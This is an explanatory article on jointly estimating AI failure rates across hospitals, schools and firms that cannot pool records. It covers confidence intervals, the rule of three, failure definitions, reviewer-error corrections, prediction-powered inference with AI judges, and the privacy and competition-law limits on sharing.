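# Estimating AI failure rates jointly across institutions that cannot share their data

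## Why one institution's records are not enough

Serious AI failures are usually rare, so a single hospital, school or firm sees too few to measure the failure rate well. Law, contract or competition often prevents institutions that use the same AI system from pooling their records. Joint estimation uses statistical and cryptographic methods to let them work out the failure rate together while each keeps its own records.

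Most of the real evidence comes from hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. About a third used it to write discharge summaries, and a third used it to summarise patients' charts for nurses changing shift. Two thirds of the hospitals with AI discharge summaries relied solely on the company that makes their electronic record system, and a single company, Epic, supplies that system to 53% of hospitals. Many hospitals therefore probably run the same summarising tool and would share any fault in it.

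Hospitals mostly check their AI on their own. According to Healthcare Dive, 79% of the US hospitals that used predictive AI (software that forecasts outcomes such as sepsis) in 2024 evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as manual and sporadic. It also cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools on the US Food and Drug Administration's register had a plan for surveillance after release.

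### Rates and intervals

A failure rate is the number of failures counted divided by the number of cases in which a failure could have happened and been counted. If reviewers read 1,000 AI summaries and find a serious error in 2, the observed rate is 0.2%. Complaints and incident reports cannot give this rate because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Drug safety has the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

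Another 1,000 summaries from the same tool might contain no serious errors, or five, so an observed rate needs a margin of error. The usual one is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate about 95% of the time if the whole exercise were repeated many times. For 2 failures in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.72%.

Published checks at single hospitals are often much smaller than that. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had 10 physicians at UC San Diego Health try a summarising tool that Epic was scaling up nationally with one standard prompt. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, and reviewers of those comments found 5 instances of invented or false statements, including one where the tool got the severity of a patient's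 narrowed heart valve wrong. If each instance fell in a different summary, the rate is 3.4%, with an interval from about 1% to 8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 draft notes from another system. The audit found 6 omissions and one draft that recorded a splint and a dressing the patient never received. One such draft in 50 is a rate of 2%, with an interval from 0.05% to 11%.

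Neither check could determine how often rare failures occur, and those are the failures that worry hospitals most. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes summaries with high factual accuracy overall and a few severe breakdowns. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, Wang and Wang (2026) likewise found, across studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork, that serious errors could occur even when average quality was good. They add that such small samples do not yield error rates that apply everywhere.

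### The rule of three

A record with no failures in it is the easiest to misread. Say a hospital has reviewed n cases and found nothing wrong. If the tool's true failure rate is p, each case passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

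(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand introduced it to a wide medical audience in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. The approximation is also close in small samples. For 20 cases it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general form for other confidence levels, which replaces the 3 with ln(1/δ), where δ is the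 accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 4.6.

The rule can also be used to find how many cases without a failure are needed to support a claim. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 such cases, as Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many cases, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* gives a figure of roughly three billion runs for a limit of one in a billion.

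Those numbers assume no failures in the cases checked, but even a good tool may fail. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. With one failure, a hospital needs about 4,700 cases in total to make the same claim, and with two, about 6,300. Someone also has to review these cases. Kahl and colleagues cite a figure of more than five minutes for a clinician to review a single chart, so 3,000 reviews would take at least 250 hours.

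### Six hospitals

In an invented example, six hospitals, A to F, use the same tool to summarise records. Reviewers at each hospital compare a sample of summaries with the original records and count the summaries that contain a serious error.

| Hospital | Failures | Reviewed cases | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4,000 | 0.20% | 0.09% to 0.39% |
| B | 5 | 2,500 | 0.20% | 0.06% to 0.47% |
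| C | 3 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.04% to 0.58% |
| D | 2 | 1,000 | 0.20% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| E | 0 | 600 | 0% | 0% to 0.50% |
| F | 6 | 400 | 1.50% | 0.55% to 3.2% |
| All six | 24 | 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.15% to 0.36% |

(E's interval is the rule-of-three bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. The other intervals leave 2.5% on each side.)

From its own records, E can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 0.5%. Its clean record is much weaker evidence than A's record of 8 failures, even though it looks better. If E's true rate were 0.24%, the rate for all six hospitals combined, E would still have no failures in 600 cases about one time in four.

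The reports add up to 24 failures in 10,000 cases, which gives a pooled estimate of 0.24%, with an interval of roughly 0.15% to 0.36%. For rare events, precision depends mostly on the number of failures. The standard error, as a share of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of that number, so it is around 35% with A's 8 failures and around 20% with all 24.

A gain of that size can settle a dispute. Suppose the vendor has promised a serious-error rate of at most 0.1%. The separate figures from A, B, C, D and E are each compatible with that promise, but the pooled interval lies wholly above 0.1%. This would still be true without F, because the other five institutions together have 18 failures in 9,600 cases, which gives an interval that starts at 0.11%.

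The pooled interval assumes that all six hospitals have the same failure rate and report honestly. F already looks different. At a rate of 0.24%, its 400 cases should have produced about one failure, but it has six. Such differences are likely because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, two users of the same program can have different failure rates if one of them more often enters the inputs that trigger its faults. The interval also assumes that reviewers are accurate, that the tool stays the same throughout the count, and that cases are independent of one another. Ten summaries of one patient's record, for instance, are not ten independent tests. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

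### Joint evaluation and joint training

The hospitals could get the pooled figure by sending all their records to one office. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) lists what deters them: liability if someone steals or misuses the data, privacy law, public distrust, and the cost of preparing the records. The estimate above requires only two numbers from each hospital, not the records themselves. In this field, each hospital is called a site, and the party that receives the sites' reports and publishes the joint figure is called the coordinator.

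Federated evaluation means testing a model at each site on local data and sending out only the results. A competition on outlining tumours in scans used MedPerf, an open platform for federated evaluation in medicine, to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. The results can also be sensitive, and two techniques help protect them. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the sites' numbers but not the individual numbers. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the published result is almost equally likely with or without any one protected unit, such as a patient's record.

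Sites can jointly evaluate risk scores as well as failure counts. A tool's risk scores are calibrated if predicted risk matches observed frequency, so that about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% go on to have the outcome. Checking calibration usually takes more data than estimating a single failure rate, because evaluators have to divide the cases into bands of risk and estimate a rate for each band.

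Joint evaluation is easy to confuse with federated learning, which is better known. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends the changes to a coordinator, which merges them. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes one such project, which trained models of patients' medical histories across health systems without storing the records together. Federated learning produces a better model, whereas joint evaluation measures a model without changing it. A hospital may also need partners for one and not the other. In that project, models that a hospital trained by itself became competitive after about 3,000 training examples. To show that a tool's failure rate is below 0.1%, a hospital needs at least 3,000 cases, and more if the tool fails on any of them.

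Joint evaluation also exposes less than joint training because, as Karargyris and colleagues note, evaluation results generally contain orders of magnitude less information than the model updates that sites exchange in training. However, the developer has to give its model to every site, which is a different kind of risk.

Even sites that train together have to solve the evaluation problem separately. *FLAM* (2026) describes how, if each site sends only a finished score and the coordinator averages the scores weighted by each site's number of cases, the result can differ from the score on the pooled data. This can happen with precision, the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, because its denominator is the number of alarms rather than the number of cases. A failure rate averaged this way exactly equals the pooled rate. Sites can avoid the problem with precision by reporting both the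 numerator and the denominator.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested joint monitoring of two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays, using past images from two NHS trusts in Britain. Each trust processed its images locally and shared only aggregated results. The researchers tracked image quality, the pattern of the tools' findings, and how often staff accepted those findings. Acceptance held steady at one trust and rose over three months at the other, perhaps because staff there had begun to trust the tools too easily. The service does not rely on confirmed diagnoses, so it is cheap to run at many sites. Without those diagnoses, it can detect that something has changed but cannot give a failure rate.

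## Agreeing on what counts as a case and as a failure

The six hospitals' pooled rate of 0.24% is meaningful only if all six counted the same thing. If A counts every wrong dose as a serious error and B counts only doses that could have harmed the patient, their combined rate measures neither kind of error. Sites therefore need a written protocol before anyone starts counting, because if they settle the details afterwards, each will be tempted to choose the definition that makes its own figures look better.

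### How much the definition matters

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions, and a hospital can apply all of them to the same patients by computer. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* to evaluate version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which scores every adult patient in hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They ran the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham for five and a half months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The study covered 198,494 encounters (individual visits or stays).

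One of their measures was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alarms that were right | Median warning time |
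|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

(The last two columns use a cut-off that balances missed cases against false alarms.)

The number of sepsis cases, which is the denominator of the model's miss rate, differs by a factor of 2.5 between definitions. The model's AUC was highest under SEP-1, but the share of its alarms that were correct was highest under Sepsis-3. That share, unlike AUC, depends partly on how common the outcome is. The model raised about 8 false alarms for each true one under Sepsis-3, 14 under SEP-1 and 16 under the surveillance definition. Two hospitals with identical patients could report any two of these figures, and a coordinator might mistake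 the gap for a real difference in safety.

The unit of counting can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version of the same model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per stay, but 0.62 when each prediction was scored separately on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The share of alarms that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from 6 false alarms for each true one to 24.

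The way the per-patient method picks scores makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Counting per prediction also has a weakness, because the result depends on the chosen time window and can depend on how staff use the alarms. Many hospitals silence repeat alarms for a while, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

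Sites that want a joint figure have to choose first whether to count by encounter or by prediction, because no fixed factor converts one count into the other. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell only from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per prediction, though the hospitals there had trained the model on their own data.

### Writing the protocol

A protocol has to specify the exact system, the unit of counting, the definition of failure, the time window, the method for sampling cases and the people who review them. The six hospitals in the example might agree on the following.

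| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the summary tool, with the vendor's standard prompt and default settings. Any change to these starts a new count. |
| Case | One discharge summary for an adult inpatient, as the tool wrote it, before a clinician edits it. No more than one per patient. |
| Failure | A false statement or an omission that could lead a clinician to give, withhold or delay treatment in a way likely to harm the patient, such as a missing severe allergy. |
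| Not a failure | Poor style, and errors that the tool copied correctly from the record. |
| Window | Summaries written from 1 January to 31 March, judged against the record as it stood when the tool ran. |
| Sample | A computer draws cases at random from the full list. Nobody may swap a drawn case for another. |
| Review | Two clinicians who did not treat the patient judge each summary independently. A third settles disagreements. |
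| Report | Cases drawn, cases reviewed, cases nobody could judge and why, failures, and cases without a failure. |

Some of these rules determine what the rate measures. Counting failures before the clinician edits the output measures the tool alone, while counting them afterward measures the tool and the clinician together and would normally give a lower number. Both counts are useful, but they should not be added together.

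The review rule resembles one in *Proposed observational study protocol for early differentiation of cytokine release syndrome*, a plan for a study of cancer patients in which two clinicians independently classify each episode of illness. They review the first 5 to 10 cases together to align their judgements, and do so again if Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is below 0.60 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers of rare failures should do this on a test set with many errors, because on ordinary summaries two reviewers who approved everything would agree every time.

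The last row is there because a lack of reports can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody reported it. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* states that "No report does not equal no occurrence" and recommends stating which events staff monitored, how often they occurred and how often they did not.

A group of schools could use a shorter protocol for a tool that flags essays as written by AI:

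- **System:** version 3 of the detector, at its default threshold.
- **Case:** one essay of at least 300 words that a student wrote in a supervised room without internet access, between September and December.
- **Failure:** a flag on such an essay.
- **Sample and report:** each school draws 200 of these essays at random and reports how many it checked and how many the detector flagged.

Because students write the essays under supervision, reviewers don't have to guess who wrote them. The denominator contains only honest essays because only those can lead to a false accusation. If schools divided by all essays, the tool would look safer wherever more students cheated. Schools need to count missed cheating separately, using essays that an AI is known to have written. For a tool that marks essays, a failure could be a mark more than one grade away from the average mark given by two teachers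 who have not seen the tool's mark.

### Sites that look harder find more

Even under one protocol, some sites will detect a larger share of their failures than others. This problem has long been familiar in medicine. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies on blood clots after serious head injuries, compared clot rates under different testing practices. The rate was 5.5% where doctors tested only patients with signs of a clot, 15.1% in a study that scanned patients on the seventh day, and 20.7% in a study that scanned them twice a week. These were different groups of patients, so some of the gap may be real, but probably not most of it.

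Hospitals also miss a lot of harm in their ordinary reporting. In *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) compared hospitals' own records with an independent review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, the review found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients, and the hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, often because they defined harm narrowly.

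A low reported rate can therefore come from a good tool or from a weak search for failures. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits reported higher infection rates. A network that ranked its members on raw counts would penalise those that looked for failures more carefully.

Giving every site the same written cases separates differences in judgement from differences between patients. *Variability in Serious Safety Event Classification among Children's Hospitals* did this with five cases, and on two of them the hospitals showed only slight or fair agreement on whether care had departed from accepted standards. In *Reliability and validity of multicentre surveillance of surgical site infections*, 14 staff who track infections judged the same cases as a medical panel. On average, 87.9% of the staff's answers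 matched the panel's, with a range from 70% to 95%. Five staff counted too few infections and four counted too many, so a correction has to allow for errors in both directions.

### Correcting for missed failures

The same approach can produce the correction. Suppose the hospitals assemble 200 summaries, and an expert panel establishes that 50 contain a serious error and 150 do not. Reviewers at each hospital then read the summaries without knowing the panel's verdicts, ideally mixed in with their normal work so that they don't read them more carefully than usual. Comparing their verdicts with the panel's gives each site's sensitivity, or detection rate, which is the share of faulty summaries its reviewers catch, and its specificity, which is the share of sound summaries they pass.

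Hospitals A and D both reported a rate of 0.20%. Say A's reviewers catch 40 of the 50 errors and D's catch 25, and neither flags a sound summary. A's detection rate is 80%, so its corrected failure rate is 0.20% / 0.8 = 0.25%. D's is 0.20% / 0.5 = 0.40%, so D's tool probably fails more often than A's. The correction adds uncertainty, since 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate from 66% to 90%. From that source alone, A's corrected rate could lie between 0.22% and 0.30%.

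If reviewers also raise false alarms, the site needs the full formula. Let θ be the true failure rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The reported rate p is made up of failures that reviewers catch and sound cases that they wrongly flag:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

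θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For rare failures, this formula is very sensitive to false alarms. If A's reviewers wrongly flag just 1 sound summary in 1,000, the corrected rate is 0.001 / 0.799, or about 0.13%, half of what it was before. The test set is too small to rule this out. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 150 sound summaries is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would make the formula give a negative failure rate. A practical solution is for a second team to check every summary that the first reviewers flag. This takes little work, since A had only 8. Once the team has removed the false alarms, the site can divide the rate of confirmed failures by its detection rate.

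### Choosing which cases to review

A hospital may produce 20,000 summaries in a quarter and have time to review 1,000. A simple random sample is the safest choice, because its failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. If some kinds of case fail more often, stratified sampling can give a more precise estimate. The hospital divides its cases into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of all cases.

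Suppose 10% of the summaries are for patients with very long records, and the tool fails on 2% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.245%. If the hospital reviews 500 summaries from each group, its estimate has about half the variance (the square of the standard error) of one from 1,000 random cases, so it is about as precise as one from 2,000 random cases. But if the true rates are 1% and 0.2%, the same split gives about 23% more variance than random sampling, because too few reviews go to the larger group.

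When sites combine their results, this hospital has to send the coordinator the size and counts of each group separately, because without weighting it would report a failure rate of about 1%, four times the true rate. Even with stratification, if the 500 ordinary summaries contain no failures, their failure rate could still be 0.6%, and they represent nine tenths of the cases. Several hospitals that use the same groups can estimate that rate more precisely by combining their results.

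Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each case its own chance of selection, higher where a failure seems more likely, and then weighting the results to compensate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined it with stratification and tested this on six datasets. For a program that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 checks chosen by the combined method gave about one ninth of the mean squared error of 100 random checks. On breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores used to select cases predicted the errors poorly. The combined method did better than random sampling on that data, but did worse than importance sampling alone on two other datasets.

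### Adding an automatic judge

Many developers now use a second AI model to judge the outputs of the first. A hospital could have such a judge read all 20,000 summaries, but it could not assume the verdicts were correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a model's answers were right, that judge would mark 60% as right.

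Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the judge with human reviewers. The judge labels everything, and reviewers check a random sample to measure the judge's bias. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average, which for a failure rate amounts to:

estimate = judge's rate in the unreviewed cases + (reviewers' rate − judge's rate in the reviewed sample)

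This example counts all errors in the summaries, including minor ones, because they are common enough to illustrate the method. The judge flags 13.5% of 20,000 unreviewed summaries. In a random sample of 600 others, reviewers find errors in 63 (10.5%) and the judge flags 84 (14%), of which 57 contain an error. The judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10.0%. This is slightly below the reviewers' 10.5% because the judge happened to flag a larger share of the sample than of the unreviewed summaries.

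The 95% interval is 8.0% to 13.0% for the reviewers' figure alone and 8.1% to 11.9% with PPI. PPI++, a tuned version, narrows the interval further by multiplying both of the judge's rates by a weight, λ, which the hospital estimates from the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. Here the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 10.2% and an interval from 8.5% to 11.8%. Reviewers working alone would have to read more than 1,300 summaries to get an interval that narrow.

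How much work a judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the reviewers'. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when the judge labels far more cases than people review, the tuned method cuts the required number of reviews by a share of about ρ². For a judge that answers yes or no, their formulas reduce to

ρ² = p(s − f)² / [(1 − p) f(1 − f)]

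where p is the true failure rate, s is the judge's sensitivity and f is the share of all cases it flags. If s equals f, the judge flags faulty and sound summaries equally often, and it saves nothing.

A judge that is good by ordinary standards can also save very little if failures are rare. The table assumes a serious-error rate of 0.24% and a judge that catches 90% of those errors.

| Sound summaries the judge wrongly flags | Reviews saved |
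|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 61% |

Without tuning, using the judge in the middle row would give an estimate with more than four times the variance of the reviewers' figure alone. Tuning prevents this in large samples. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, prove that PPI with the best weight is never worse than human review alone, but a hospital has to estimate that weight from its reviewed cases. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that, with 27 reviewed cases, the judge helps only if its correlation with the reviewers exceeds 0.2.

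Hospital E, with no failures in 600 reviews, could not use the method. Its reviewers' verdicts are all the same, so they have no correlation with the judge's. The estimated weight is zero, and the formula returns a rate of 0% with an interval of zero width. E would have to go back to the rule of three.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer an alternative for small samples. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the reviewed cases make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. However, the estimate is biased if the judge's true error rates lie outside the range.

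PPI depends on how the site picks the cases for review. If reviewers mostly see summaries that clinicians complained about, both the PPI estimate and the reviewers' own rate will be wrong. Song and colleagues confirmed this effect of biased selection in simulations with housing data. They also found that if the model was trained on the same cases later used to correct it, 90% intervals could contain the true value only about half the time. If a sample includes several summaries per patient, the saving depends on the correlation across patients. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the formulas.

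### Using one judge at several sites

*Federated Prediction-Powered Inference from Decentralized Data* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) extends PPI to sites that do not share their records. Each site computes the judge's rate and the correction, then sends both to a coordinator with their variances and the site's case counts. The coordinator averages the sites' estimates, weighting each by the site's number of cases.

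Suppose the hospital above, with 20,600 summaries in all, joins a smaller one with 5,150. The judge flags 8% of the smaller hospital's summaries, but reviewers there find that the judge misses many errors, so the local correction is +4 points. The estimates are 10% for the larger hospital and 12% for the smaller one. Weighted by their shares of the summaries, 0.8 and 0.2, they give a joint rate of 10.4%.

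Each site should review its own sample to measure the judge's bias. Measuring the bias once and applying the result everywhere would take less work, but in this example it would give the smaller hospital a rate of 8% − 3.5% = 4.5%, less than half of its own estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges do vary this much. The paper measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In simulations with a gap of 0.3, a shared correction made comparisons between models less accurate than no correction. Fiedler compared models rather than hospitals, but hospitals' notes also differ in style and content.

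The interval that Luo and colleagues propose divides the variance of the correction by the total number of reviewed cases. This works if every site reviews the same share of its cases, as in their initial experiments with five equal sites, but it can make the interval too narrow when the shares differ. Suppose two hospitals have 10,000 summaries each, and one reviews 900 while the other reviews 100. Each hospital contributes half of the joint rate, so most of the error comes from the smaller sample, and the true interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one the formula gives. The coordinator can avoid this by computing each site's variance from its own sample, multiplying it by the square of the site's weight, and adding up the results.

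## Choosing who receives the data and who computes the result

Once the six hospitals have agreed on what to count, someone has to combine their results. Most simply, they could all send their reviewed records to one member, which would check the verdicts and compute the rate. US privacy law mostly rules this out for hospitals, and schools and firms face their own obstacles.

### What stops sites from pooling their records

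The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, lets a hospital use patient records for its own quality checks. Without the patient's authorisation, it may send them to another hospital for that hospital's checks only if both hospitals have or had a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. This condition appears in *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Most of hospital A's patients have probably never been to hospital B, so A cannot simply send B its 4,000 reviewed summaries.

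Under HIPAA, several hospitals can instead hire the same "business associate", a contractor that handles patient records on their behalf. eCFR's *Definitions* defines "data aggregation" as such a contractor combining its clients' records to analyse their operations, and the contract may permit this under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Quality assessment counts as one of these operations only if producing general knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study, so hospitals that mainly want to publish research need a different legal basis.

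Hospitals can also remove everything that could identify a patient. HIPAA's requirements then no longer apply, according to *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. Identifying details are harder to remove from discharge summaries than from tables of numbers, because names, dates and places can appear anywhere in the text.

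Under the U.S. Department of Education's regulations for the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a US school normally needs signed and dated written consent, from a parent or an older student, before disclosing identifiable information from the student's records. An exception covers organisations that conduct studies for schools to validate predictive tests, administer student aid or improve instruction. The school has to sign an agreement that states the study's purpose, scope and duration, and the organisation has to destroy the identifiable information when it no longer needs it. Testing an essay detector might count as improving instruction, but this is debatable. A school can avoid the question by sending out only the number of essays it checked and the number flagged, unless those numbers are small enough to identify a particular student.

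Firms worry more about commercial secrets. The U.S. Code (2021) protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a firm that gave rivals a detailed log of its AI failures without a confidentiality agreement could lose that protection. A contract with the AI vendor may also restrict what a customer can disclose. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals' data use agreements cover rights to model outputs and local performance data. A hospital that wants to join a joint estimate should check that its agreement lets it share its own failure counts before signing it.

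Competition law also limits what firms can share. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that an exchange of commercially sensitive information between competitors can break EU law by itself, even without an agreement on prices. Sensitive information includes costs, capacity and strategy, but generally not technical issues that concern a whole industry. Totals that nobody can trace to one firm are less risky than individual figures, though in a market with a few stable rivals even totals can help firms collude. A pooled failure rate for a tool that all the firms buy from the same vendor is therefore probably safe, but a table of each firm's rate is more doubtful because it could reveal how well each firm's service works.

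Using an intermediary does not remove the risk, since EU law can hold the intermediary liable too. The risk depends on what the members can see. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*, the European Commission holds that members of a data pool should in principle have access only to their own data and the final aggregate.

American firms have less guidance than they used to. Hunton's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors* describes a former "safety zone" in which the authorities would not normally challenge an exchange of information. A third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five participants, none with more than 25% of the weight. The Justice Department withdrew that assurance in February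 2023 (*Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements*). It and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the two agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance, including on data sharing.

Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in a lawsuit alleging that turkey producers exchanged confidential prices through a benchmarking service. The department took no position on who should win, and the case concerns prices rather than safety.

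The old safety zone is no longer a legal defence, but a cautious group might still use it as a design rule. The six hospitals meet its minimum of five participants, but A supplies 40% of the cases, which is above the 25% limit. To keep every share within that limit, A and B could each submit no more than 1,750 cases, which would shrink the pool from 10,000 cases to 7,000.

### Four arrangements

Sites can work within these limits in four main ways.

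| Arrangement | What leaves the site | Whom the sites must trust | What the coordinator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted registry | A record of each case, such as the AI's output and the clinician's report, usually without names | The registry, to protect the records and analyse them fairly | Individual cases, gaps in the data, and whether every site used the same definition |
| Confidential incident reporting | A description of each failure that someone chooses to report | The reporting body, to keep its sources confidential | The details and likely cause of a reported failure |
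| Local analysis | A summary table, such as failures and cases | Each other, to count correctly, and the coordinator, to keep each site's figures private | Whether the figures are plausible and how much sites differ |
| Cryptographic computation | Numbers in masked or encrypted form | Each other, to count correctly, and the software and enough of the participants, to keep the numbers hidden | The total, and any rule that a validity proof covers |

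(A validity proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number satisfies a stated rule, such as lying in a permitted range.)

The differences matter most when one site has an unusual result, as hospital F does with 6 failures in 400 cases. A registry could read F's six faulty summaries and might find that they all came from scanned paper records. With summary tables, the coordinator would see that F's rate was high and could ask F to investigate. An incident-reporting body might hear about one or two of the failures, but it could not tell that F's rate was unusual. If the hospitals used secure aggregation to reveal only their totals, the coordinator would see 24 failures in 10,000 cases and could not tell that F was different unless the hospitals had also agreed to compute a measure of how much their rates differ.

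Cryptographic computation is therefore a poor choice for sites that mainly want to learn from each other's problems. It suits competitors better, because each firm sees only its own figures and the total, as the Commission recommends for data pools. No intermediary holds a list of every firm's failure rates that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. But the method does not make the counts accurate. If a firm enters a wrong number, the total is still wrong, and the error is harder to find.

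For the six hospitals, local analysis is probably enough. They have a written protocol and their own reviewers, and the coordinator needs to see that F is different. A registry is more attractive when sites lack the staff to review cases themselves or have not settled on a definition of failure, because it can apply a new definition to all the old cases.

### A registry that compares AI with radiologists

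The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI for facilities that use AI to read scans. According to its *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site installs software that sends the registry the AI's results, the radiologist's written report, technical information about the scan, and patient demographics. The site must first remove identifying details, except the scan date, and can preview the data before the software sends them. It also signs a business associate agreement and pays a fee of $1,500 to $12,500, depending on how many locations and radiologists it has.

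The registry uses a large language model, rather than experts rereading the scans, to check the AI's results. The model reads each radiologist's report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull, and the registry compares that answer with the AI's result. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic, 2025) describes the resulting monthly dashboard, which shows a facility's agreement rate next to the national rate for the same AI product and task. Organisations cannot see each other's figures. If disagreements increase, a facility can download those cases and match them to its own patients inside its firewall.

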